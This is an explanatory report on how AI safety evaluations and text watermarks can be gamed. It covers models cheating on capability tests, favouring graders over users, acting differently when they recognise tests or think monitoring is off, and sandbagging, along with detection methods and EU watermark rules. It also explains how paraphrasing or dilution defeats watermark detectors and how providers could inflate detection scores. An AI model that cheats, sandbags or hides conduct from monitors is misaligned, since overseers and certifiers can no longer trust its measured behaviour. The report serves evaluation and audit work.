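| A detailed list of banned actions, with automatic failure | 8.5% | 185 | 174 |

Without being told to, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 37% of passes involved cheating. The only model that never tried to cheat, an older DeepSeek model, passed no challenges in that condition. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, only two of them without cheating.

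Dreadnode's rate without instructions differs from the US figure of 0.3% for Cybench partly because the two were counted differently. Hamin and Edelman counted confirmed successes as a share of all records, which would put Dreadnode's rate at about 15%. It's also debatable whether a model with a search tool and no rule against using it is cheating when it searches for the answer. The score overstates the model's hacking skill either way, so the distinction matters little to a buyer or certifier.

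Models also solved more challenges honestly after they were told not to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight honest passes and 11 dishonest ones to 20 honest passes under the simple rule. A dishonest pass therefore leaves the model's skill unmeasured, and the model may still be able to solve the challenge honestly. The strictest instructions also included a notice that the evaluation was monitored, so the 8.5% rate is poor evidence of how the models would behave without monitoring.

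Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding the tasks on which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

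If the test measures a dangerous capability, an inflated score at least errs on the side of caution, because a high score counts against release. But a certifier who counts the cheating as failure may underestimate the capability. Dreadnode's results suggest that the most informative correction is to repeat the task with the shortcut removed.

### How training can favour the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly. If the grader always rewards what the developer intends, a model that seeks the grader's approval will behave the same as one that does what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about the grader.

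The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that all treat a claim as true. The model then tends to act as though it were. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised it as a test.

The researchers prepared two copies of each model. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The researchers had to set the grader against another authority because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that others wanted the same thing. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

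| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. The larger change, the fall to 9%, suggests that its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. The researchers suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, since both of the early version's rates were well below its starting point.

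The same trend appeared, less strongly, in neutral matters of coding style. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Its preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers also checked the method on models that other training had made eager to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

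These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the product that OpenAI released, but they show that training for capability alone can produce this tendency. In a separate comparison, training one of OpenAI's open models to cheat on tasks raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

Safety training can have a similar problem. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training meant to stop models from acting covertly reduced measured covert actions, but the models' reasoning also mentioned testing more often. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes causal evidence from the study that reasoning about the test can reduce covert actions and that removing this reasoning can increase them. Some of the measured improvement may therefore appear only during tests. Højmark and colleagues add that the training carried over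 to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.

The training may still have really reduced covert behaviour while awareness grew. In the formula above, raising b makes a model safer even if a rises too. But the test score alone cannot show how much a and b each rose.

### Making tests harder to game

A developer can try to stop a model from changing its behaviour when it recognises a test. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, trains models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about how they behave in use. One version, which trains on synthetic documents about cooperating with evaluators, closed 70 to 100% of the gap between test and deployment behaviour in five of seven settings. In the other two, it did about as well as training on control documents or a prompt asking for cooperation.

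The absolute changes were sometimes small. On GPT-4.1-mini, a gap of five percentage points fell to zero, while documents promoting the opposite attitude raised it to 20. The method can therefore widen the gap as well as close it, and an outsider who sees only test results couldn't tell which documents the developer had used. Confirming that the gap has closed still requires observing the model in conditions that it does not identify as a test.

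More realistic tests would provide those conditions. In one set of simulated research jobs at an AI company, GPT-5 and three Claude models could not reliably distinguish the tests from real coding sessions. But many standard tests are easy to spot. Li and colleagues found that, on a subset of the benchmarks in their collection, three leading models identified the transcript as a test in more than 83% of their answers on average.

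Testers can make a test more realistic by starting from a real conversation and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how real it looked to other models, even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages. A test built this way may be much more natural than a list of harmful requests, but the tester should still measure how recognisable it is as a test.

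Auditors with permission to fine-tune a model can instead let it recognise the test and change what it believes about the consequences. Haroen and colleagues told models that monitoring was off, then trained them on documents that made the claim credible. Because no model had hidden its behaviour without being told to, they first instructed some models to pursue a goal and conceal it. When told that monitoring was off, Kimi K2.6, playing a sales assistant, withheld unwelcome facts from a customer in 11% of runs before the training and 90% afterwards. DeepSeek V3.1 cheated on impossible coding tasks in 16% of runs without monitoring before the training and 58% afterwards. It never cheated when told that monitoring was on.

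The training may also change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. In another coding test, Kimi's cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. The researchers therefore look at the difference between the monitored and unmonitored rates. They treat a widening difference as evidence of concealment, but do not treat the absence of one as proof that the model is concealing nothing.

### Detecting sandbagging

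Hidden ability is harder to find than hidden misbehaviour, because a model that performs badly may just be bad at the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the organisers could use to verify that the models had the ability. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

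The auditing team did not know which of the five models were sandbagging. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internal values, then classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

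The most effective technique was to train each model on a single correct worked answer from the test. This restored full performance in every model that was sandbagging, but it also improved some that were not, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

That distinction matters more for accusing a developer than for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the certifier can use the higher score whatever caused the improvement. The certifier needs enough access to train the model, and the worked answer must come from the same kind of test. Training on tests where the model was already doing its best did not restore the ability it was hiding on other tests.

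Taylor and colleagues warn that their planted passwords may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that a model develops on its own. Their tests also had clear right answers, while real assessments of dangerous capabilities can involve long, open-ended work. However, a model that reasons its way into underperforming may leave evidence in its chain of thought, as o3 did in the chemistry test. The models in the contest had no such reasoning to find.

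### What a developer owes once it knows

Developers decide what to tell certifiers about their models' ability to recognise tests, although they do not choose whether the models learn it. All 12 models in Li and colleagues' study scored well above chance at recognising tests, so a leading developer can no longer plausibly assume that its own model cannot. Recognition alone does not justify refusing a certificate, but it does give the developer reason to check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A developer that decides not to check should not get the benefit of the doubt.

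Li and colleagues recommend publishing test-awareness scores beside safety results. The developer should say how it obtained the awareness scores, since the same Claude model can score 80% or 2.3% depending on the method. If the developer has also run the safety test with the model's test-recognition signal damped, the certifier needs both safety scores. When the model does worse with the signal damped, the developer should have to explain why the better score reflects how the model behaves for customers.

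A developer also should not train a model to stop mentioning tests and then present the absence of such remarks as progress. METR praised OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. O'Brien wants policymakers to set minimum standards for keeping reasoning readable and to give independent evaluators secure access to models' internal values, training information and internal test results. He also calls for stronger monitoring after release, which could reveal a gap that pre-release tests missed.

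Evaluators should sometimes give no verdict. Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model had so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. A certifier needs the same option, because a certificate limited to pass or fail can't show that the result is uncertain.

A model that shows fewer faults is not necessarily safer. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating and concealment partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not normally get before a release.

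## How a text watermark is detected and where detection is weak

A model has little chance to game a watermark check by itself, because ordinary code adds the mark as it picks each word, and the same code runs whether or not anyone is testing. Measurement error is a bigger problem, because a detector can miss text that the provider did mark and occasionally flags text that a person wrote. Both error rates depend on how the mark works and on the kind of text.

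A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today is", the model might give "warm" 30%, "cold" 25% and "sunny" 20%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Any of the three would read well, and a watermark uses a secret key to influence which one is drawn. This influence can't be detected from a single token, but over many tokens it produces a pattern that the holder of the key can measure.

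### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a scheme that many later ones build on. It repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, as usual.
2. A program combines the secret key with the preceding token, or the last few tokens, to seed a random number generator.
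3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
4. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token.

The split depends on the preceding words, so the same word can be green in one place and red in another. Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance then rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a 99% chance, its green alternative's chance rises only from 1% to about 7%, so the red word usually still appears.

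The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens out of T, and the detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count, g, is above that:

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

For a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.1. A passage with 80 green tokens has a z of about 4.9, and one with 60 has a z of about 1.6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text if z is above 4, which here takes at least 75 green tokens, so they would flag only the passage with 80. Leaving the other unflagged seems right, since about 6% of unmarked passages would contain 60 or more green tokens by chance.

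A z of 4 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 if the count follows a normal distribution. This approximation is rough for such rare events. It puts the chance that an unmarked passage has 80 or more green tokens at about one in two million, while the exact binomial calculation puts it at about one in 450,000. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact calculation in its green-list scheme, which is designed to let outsiders verify a detector's result.

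Repeated phrases can also skew the detector's result. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography that repeats the full name fifty times gains fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated combination only once.

### Tournament sampling and distortion

The green list changes how often the model uses each word, which can make its output worse. When Luan and colleagues watermarked a small model's output with δ = 3, the share of programming problems it solved fell from 54.9% to 50.0%. With two older green-list schemes, the share fell to about 46 or 47%.

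SynthID-Text, a scheme from Google DeepMind, can avoid most of this cost. Google has used it in Gemini since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that all new Claude models would carry a watermark based on it, according to Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it chooses each token:

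1. A program computes a seed from the key and the four preceding tokens.
2. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a separate set of scores for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. The program draws candidates at random from the model's own probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and a likely word may appear among them several times.
4. The program pairs the candidates. The one with the higher score in each pair goes through, and chance settles ties. The winners meet in the next round, which uses the next set of scores, and the last remaining token goes into the text.

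The paper's experiments mostly use 30 rounds. That many rounds would take about a billion candidates per token, so the program calculates the outcome probabilities directly. The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for each token in a text and averages them. The average should be about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Drawing the candidates from the model's own probabilities limits the distortion. Suppose the model gives a common word a 90% chance and a rare word 10%. The table shows the common word's chance of appearing under one tournament round and under a green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

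| What the key does | One tournament round | Green list |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the common word | 99% | 99% |
| Favours the rare word | 81% | 55% |
| Treats both alike (half of all cases) | 90% | 90% |
| Average over all keys | 90% | 83% |

In the tournament, the key still pushes each choice one way or the other, and the detector measures those pushes, but they cancel out on average. Researchers call a scheme distortion-free if it preserves the model's probabilities in this way. The green list is not distortion-free, because it raises the rare word's average chance from 10% to 17%.

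The distortion-free guarantee applies to one response at a time. A provider normally uses the same key for many responses, so repeated answers to one prompt become more alike. In the older Gumbel-max scheme, which is also distortion-free, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. SynthID-Text also has a distorting mode, in which more than two candidates compete in each match. This mode makes the watermark easier to detect but the text somewhat worse. An auditor who knows only that a provider uses SynthID-Text therefore knows little about how detectable its output is.

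### Length and entropy

Longer texts are easier to detect because the evidence accumulates. If a share q of the tokens in marked text is green, then

average z = (q − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25 and 40% of tokens green, the average z reaches 4 at about 133 tokens, and at that length the detector would catch roughly half of such texts. With 30% green, the average reaches 4 at 1,200 tokens. Cutting the excess over γ from 15 percentage points to 5 makes the required text nine times as long. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives the same inverse-square relationship for detectors that try to recognise AI text without a watermark.

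The size of the excess depends largely on entropy, which is how much choice the model has for its next word. Partway through a standard programming loop, there may be only one sensible way to continue. A green list can hardly change that choice, and in a tournament nearly all the candidates would be the same token. A person would write the same thing there too, so the text contains little evidence of who wrote it.

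Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens with a small model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and detected the watermark in 98.4% of them. All the misses were in the lowest quarter by entropy. They included an ice-hockey bulletin in a fixed format and a near-copy of a published article that the model had apparently memorised.

Entropy also varies between models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have less of it, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. Results from a small, old model may therefore overstate how well detection works on a current chatbot. Temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are, also affects entropy, so an auditor should test at the temperature that customers get.

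### Detection rates on open models

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues published measurements of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the public implementation in its distortion-free mode. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions and attempted 364 programming problems ten times each, both with and without the watermark. At each text length, the researchers set the detection threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of unwatermarked answers.

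For prose, the detector caught 39% of watermarked answers at 200 tokens on both Gemma and Llama. At 400 tokens, it caught 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. An auditor who checked a single 200-token prose answer from a provider that watermarked everything would therefore miss the watermark more often than not.

Detection on code was close to chance. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. The code samples were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. For 25% to 31% of the code samples, the output was identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell the two versions apart.

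The measurements come from two fairly small models, English prompts and one watermark configuration. They also used a basic detector that averaged the scores from all rounds equally, although later rounds carry less signal. Google also distributes a detector trained on examples of marked and unmarked text, and Dathathri and colleagues found that this kind performs better. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as detection rates for Gemini or Claude, whose exact settings are not public.

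Other schemes have done much better. Luan and colleagues detected 93.6% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200, with a nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000. But their scheme distorts the model's word choices, which makes it worse at coding, as described above. They also tested it on a model that only continued web text, and the output of such a model probably has more entropy than that of one trained to answer questions.

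A better detector can help without any change to the text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a distortion-free scheme from Meta whose detector uses a second model to estimate where the first had a real choice of token, and gives those tokens more weight. In a test on 400-token answers from a model with 27 billion parameters, the median watermarked answer got a score that, without this weighting, unmarked text would reach about once in 60,000 times. Weights from a small helper model lowered that rate to about one in 1.6 million. Weights from the original model lowered it to about one in 160 million, but took far more memory.

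TextSeal detected only 63.3% of answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The answers covered five languages and averaged about 150 tokens. Meta researchers also found TextSeal stronger than SynthID-Text, but they scored SynthID-Text with a simple statistical test rather than its trained detector, so the real gap may be smaller.

| Scheme | Text | False-positive rate | Detected |
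|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, distortion-free (Nemecek and colleagues) | Answers, 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| The same | Answers, 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |
| TextSeal, distortion-free (Sander and colleagues) | Answers, about 150 tokens on average | 0.1% | 63% |
| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 1 (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | News, 200 tokens | About 0.003% | 73% |
| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 2 (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | News, 200 tokens | About 0.003% | 99% |
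| Green list, γ = 0.5, δ = 3 (Luan and colleagues) | Web text, 200 tokens | 0.001% | 99% |

The rows don't give a ranking of the schemes, because they also differ in model and type of text. They show that a detection rate means little without the text's length, its type and the false-positive rate.

Watermarks in code may be easier to detect than the SynthID-Text result suggests. In *Signature filtering*, Hong, Chen and Yu (2026) add a second stage to the detector. If the ordinary test finds no watermark, their program deletes short phrases that weakened the signal in earlier samples, then tests the remaining text. They trained one filter on 1,000 texts and applied it to 50,000, nearly all of them new. For Python code with a weak green-list mark, detection rose from 10% to 89%, with 1% false positives. For web text, it rose from 9% to 83%, but with 6% false positives. That is far above the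 test's nominal rate of about 3 in 100,000, probably because the filter also removes red phrases from human text. The paper also reports detection rates of up to 100%, but for filters trained on every text in the test. A provider that changed its key would have to retrain the filter.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more marked text. In the weakest green-list setting in the table, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 cut detection from 73% to 48%. An auditor can use a strict threshold when the watermark signal is strong, but must otherwise accept either more false alarms or more missed text.

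The choice matters most when marked text is rare. Suppose a platform checks a million texts, of which 10,000 carry the watermark. A detector that catches 39% of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 3,900 texts and wrongly flag 9,900, so most of the texts it flagged would be unmarked. A detector that catches 99.4% with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would correctly flag 9,940 and wrongly flag about ten. Nemecek and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI cited false alarms at scale as a reason it had not released its text watermark.

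A detector's actual false-positive rate can also differ from the rate its formula predicts. Luan and colleagues ran three green-list detectors on a million unmarked web texts, at a setting that should have produced about ten false positives. Their own detector produced six and the simplest older scheme produced ten, but a more elaborate one produced 136. Sander and colleagues ran a similar check on a million Wikipedia passages and found that TextSeal's false-positive rate never exceeded the nominal rate. An auditor should repeat this check on the kind of text it expects to see, because the rate for contracts or sports results may differ from the rate for encyclopaedia articles.

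Trained detectors are harder to calibrate because their estimate of the probability that a text is watermarked depends on the texts used in training. Sander and colleagues avoided SynthID-Text's trained detector partly because it has no guaranteed false-positive rate and generalizes poorly to other kinds of text. The objection is fair, but an auditor with enough unmarked text of the right kind could measure the false-positive rate directly.

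A detector can also abstain when a result is doubtful. Google's public detector labels a text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. Dathathri and colleagues show that abstaining on doubtful texts can achieve a 95% detection rate with 1% false positives on the rest. Abstaining makes sense when a wrong accusation would do harm. But a provider could then report 95% even if its detector abstained on much of the provider's output, so a certifier should ask for the abstention rate too.

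### Mixed and rewritten text

People often paste a few AI-written paragraphs into a longer document, and the unmarked words around them dilute the signal. If someone adds 800 tokens of human writing to the passage with 80 green tokens out of 200, about 200 of the added tokens will be green by chance. The count is then 280 out of 1,000, and z falls from 4.9 to 2.2. The detector no longer flags the document, even though the marked passage is unchanged.

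A detector can search for marked sections instead of scoring the whole document. It must allow for the number of sections it tries, since one may score highly by luck. Sander and colleagues placed 400 marked tokens inside longer human-written documents. Scoring the whole document stopped working once the document reached around 4,000 tokens, even with a lenient threshold of one false alarm in a hundred. The search still found the marked passage in a document of 12,000 tokens. It became less reliable when the researchers split the 400 tokens into five pieces, because each was too short to stand out.

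When a person writes a text and asks a model to improve it, the result may carry the watermark even though the ideas and most of the sentences are the person's own. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that its mark records the model's involvement, not authorship. Few error rates have been published for such text, and the usual false-positive rate doesn't cover it because that rate applies only to text written without the watermark key. A positive result therefore doesn't prove to a school or employer that someone didn't write a text.

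Editing weakens the signal. The detector works out each token's list from the words before it, so changing one word also randomises the scores of the next few. Light editing usually leaves enough of the original text for a detector to find the mark in a long passage, but thorough rewording does not. When Luan and colleagues had another model paraphrase their marked texts, the detection rate fell below 10%, even at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, and none of the schemes they tested remained reliable.

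People reword text for ordinary reasons, so failing to detect a watermark in text found online is only weak evidence that the provider didn't add one. The provider may have marked the text before someone reworded it, or the text may have come from a person or a model that doesn't use a watermark. An auditor who wants to know whether a provider marks its output should collect the text directly from the provider, before anyone edits it.

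### Images, audio and signed metadata

Images and audio have much more room for a watermark than text does. A photograph has millions of pixel values and a second of recorded sound has tens of thousands of samples. A program can change many of these slightly without anyone noticing, but it can't change a word slightly. A single picture can therefore carry a strong signal, which a two-sentence reply can't, and designers can spread the signal so that it survives ordinary compression or resizing. Detection is still statistical, and heavy editing can weaken the mark, so the auditor still needs measured error rates. Google uses the name SynthID for its image, audio and text watermarks, but a good result on images is not evidence that the text watermark works.

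Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin that the provider attaches to the file rather than hiding in its content. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. C2PA is a widely used standard for doing this with media files. A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a high z-score because nobody can produce one by chance, and Luan and colleagues consider it a more direct link to the moment of generation. But the record only helps while it stays with the file, and it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. Nemecek and colleagues also warn that a file's metadata may contradict its watermark after someone edits the file, and they want a shared standard for keeping the two consistent or detecting when they disagree.

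## Passing a watermark check without marking all output

A provider with an effective watermark can still leave much of its output undetectable, because the provider decides what to mark and what to test. In Europe, these decisions now have legal consequences.

### What the rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", allowing for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those already on the market.

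The Act sets no minimum detection rate. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part that covers providers. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but according to the Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

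For most content, the Code requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Lawyers disagree about whether short texts need one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says that texts of under 200 tokens do not, while Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that they do, but with looser reliability requirements. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) also describes the duty as starting above 200 tokens, which supports Freshfields' reading.

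The Code's other main commitments for providers are:

- **Reliability:** The detector must have low error rates on varied samples, including content from other sources.
- **Robustness:** Detection must hold up under ordinary changes, such as replaced words or translation, and under deliberate attack.
- **Free detection:** Providers must offer a detection tool, normally at no charge. They may restrict a text detector to verified experts while its results are unreliable.
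- **Interoperability:** By 2 February 2027, people must be able to check a watermark without trying every provider's detector in turn. Providers could achieve this through a common interface or a shared service.

Signatories must test their systems before launch. Until recognised methods exist, they may use internal benchmarks and industry practice, according to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). They may bring in independent experts but do not have to. A provider can therefore design its own test, run it and report the result.

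California and China rely less on text watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, applies from 2 August 2026 to providers with more than a million monthly users. It requires them to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text but only encourage watermarks. They require visible labels in many situations and hidden labels in file metadata.

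### Which outputs carry the mark

A provider may mark the output of only some models, products or settings. If it marks its chatbot but not the interface that software companies use, a test of the chatbot will give a good score without covering the provider's other output. Such gaps often have innocent causes. For instance, adding a watermark to an old model takes engineering work, and a partner's platform may not support every kind of mark.

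In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. It warned that the watermark may be unreliable on six of the older ones if someone changes the temperature or either of two other settings that limit which tokens the model can choose. A test at the default settings would miss this problem. Companies that build products on these models need to test at the settings they use, because they remain responsible for compliance even when they rely on someone else's marking, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains.

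Code is the largest category of output that a provider might leave unmarked, because it has few free choices of token, which makes it hard to watermark. In the first draft of the Code of Practice, the European Commission (2025) asked for advice on feasible ways to mark software code and very short texts. Nemecek and colleagues assume that the legal duty to mark output covers code, but the law firm William Fry reports that under the Commission's Guidelines on Article 50, source code is a technical output outside Article 50(2).

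That probably settles the matter in practice, though not in law. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Guidelines are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, but they are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (20 July 2026) says that the Guidelines become applicable only after formal adoption, once all the translations are ready.

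A certifier can still ask whether a provider practises faithful marking, which means marking all the output it has declared it will mark. A provider that promises to mark only prose, and does so, meets this standard even if most of its output is code. A vague declaration therefore makes the standard less useful. Anthropic's help page says that watermarks apply to all text from supported models, while its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the watermark isn't applied where an exact output is required and that code generally has less of it. Both statements can be true if "all text" means every kind of text rather than every token, but a customer could not work out from them how much of Claude's code is detectable.

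### How a 58% detection rate becomes 95%

Suppose that 60% of the passages a provider generates are prose and 40% are code. Its detector flags 95% of the prose and 2% of the code. The share of all passages that it flags is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 2% = 57.8%

or about 58%. If the provider tests only prose, it will report 95%. Neither figure is false, and the watermark is the same in both cases. The 37-point difference comes entirely from the choice of samples. The 2% for code may not even reflect the watermark, since a detector with a 2% false-positive rate would flag that much unmarked code.

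The prose-only score also gives the provider no reason to improve detection of its code. If the provider found a way to detect 30% of its code, the overall rate would rise to 69%, but the reported score would stay at 95%. The score would also stay at 95% if the provider stopped marking code altogether.

Even a test that includes code can overstate how much of a provider's output is detectably watermarked if it counts every passage equally, because code passages may be much longer than prose ones. If code made up 80% of the tokens, only about 21% of the generated text would be in passages that the detector flags.

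If the Guidelines are right that code is outside Article 50(2), the 95% figure is a fair measure of legal compliance. But it is misleading if the provider presents it as the share of all its output that people can detect. The simplest remedy is to publish the detection rate for each type of content beside that type's share of output.

### Strength and entropy cutoffs

A provider can also control how strongly the watermark influences word choice, and a stronger setting is easier to detect. It could use a strong setting for the check and then give customers a weaker one. If it recognised the auditor's account, it could apply the strong setting only to that account, which would be a defeat device in Ferrara's sense if undisclosed.

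Developers have commercial reasons to prefer a weak watermark. In an OpenAI survey reported by Search Engine Journal, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark. When Anthropic announced its watermark, some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to press reports that Nemecek and colleagues cite.

But a provider may choose a weak watermark setting simply to protect quality. Nemecek and colleagues compared programs written with and without SynthID-Text in its distortion-free mode. With the watermark on, the share of Llama's programs that passed their tests fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. Gemma's programs showed no measurable loss, and neither did prose from either model. Choosing a weak setting for this reason isn't wrong, as long as the provider tests the same setting it uses in its product.

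Some schemes also leave a token unmarked when the model has too little choice, meaning the entropy is below a cutoff set by the provider. Using a cutoff is often good engineering. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which marking every token made generated code less likely to work, while marking only the high-entropy tokens largely fixed the problem.

It can also raise a score while reducing the amount of detectable text. Suppose that a provider generates 1,000 passages and leaves out of its test any with too few tokens above the cutoff:

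| Entropy cutoff | Passages tested | Passages flagged | Reported score | Share of all passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 720 | 80% | 72% |
| High | 600 | 570 | 95% | 57% |

The figures are invented, but the effect is general. A higher cutoff removes the passages that are hardest to detect, so the score improves even though the detector catches fewer passages overall.

According to Nemecek and colleagues, no provider discloses whether it uses a cutoff, where the cutoff is, or how much output falls below it. Anthropic's statement that it does not apply the watermark to forced choices does not establish whether it uses a cutoff, because in tournament sampling a token with no real alternative carries no signal with or without one.

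### Test samples and edited text

A provider can raise its score by testing long, open-ended answers. Because detection improves with length, a test on essays would produce a much higher score than one on customer-service replies. Public prompt collections often contain requests for essays and explanations, and a provider might choose one just because other researchers use it. The Code's requirement for varied samples helps, but the provider still decides how many of each kind to include.

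Robustness scores depend on how the provider edits the samples. Delbianco and colleagues worked out what happens when someone replaces words at random. In a scheme that uses the four preceding tokens to seed each choice, as SynthID-Text does, a token still carries its signal only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If the editor replaces a share δ of the tokens, the share that still carries a signal is

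ρ = (1 − δ)⁵

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves a fraction ρ = 59% of the signal-carrying positions intact. The strength of the evidence falls with the square of ρ, to about 35%, because the damaged positions stay in the text and dilute the average, and the detector has no way to exclude them. If the text were simply shorter, with no damaged positions, 59% of the evidence would remain. Reaching the same confidence as before would take nearly three times as much text.

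A provider that overlooked this dilution would overstate its watermark's robustness, and could easily do so in good faith. For texts with 4,000 scored tokens, Delbianco and colleagues calculate that the provider would claim its watermark tolerates the replacement of 36% of tokens, when the true limit in their simulation was 20%. Both figures assume a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The simulation used artificial word probabilities, one tournament round and random replacement, so the exact limits do not apply to Gemini or Claude. A provider could avoid the mistake by editing real samples and measuring the result, which the Code's robustness tests already call for.

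### The detection threshold

Lowering the detector's threshold is the easiest way to raise a detection rate, because it requires no change to the text or the watermark. For example, green-list passages of 675 tokens have an average z-score of 3 if 30% of their tokens are green and 25% would be green by chance. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 raises the share of these passages that the detector flags from about 18% to about 82%, but it also raises the false-positive rate from less than one in 10,000 to about 2%.

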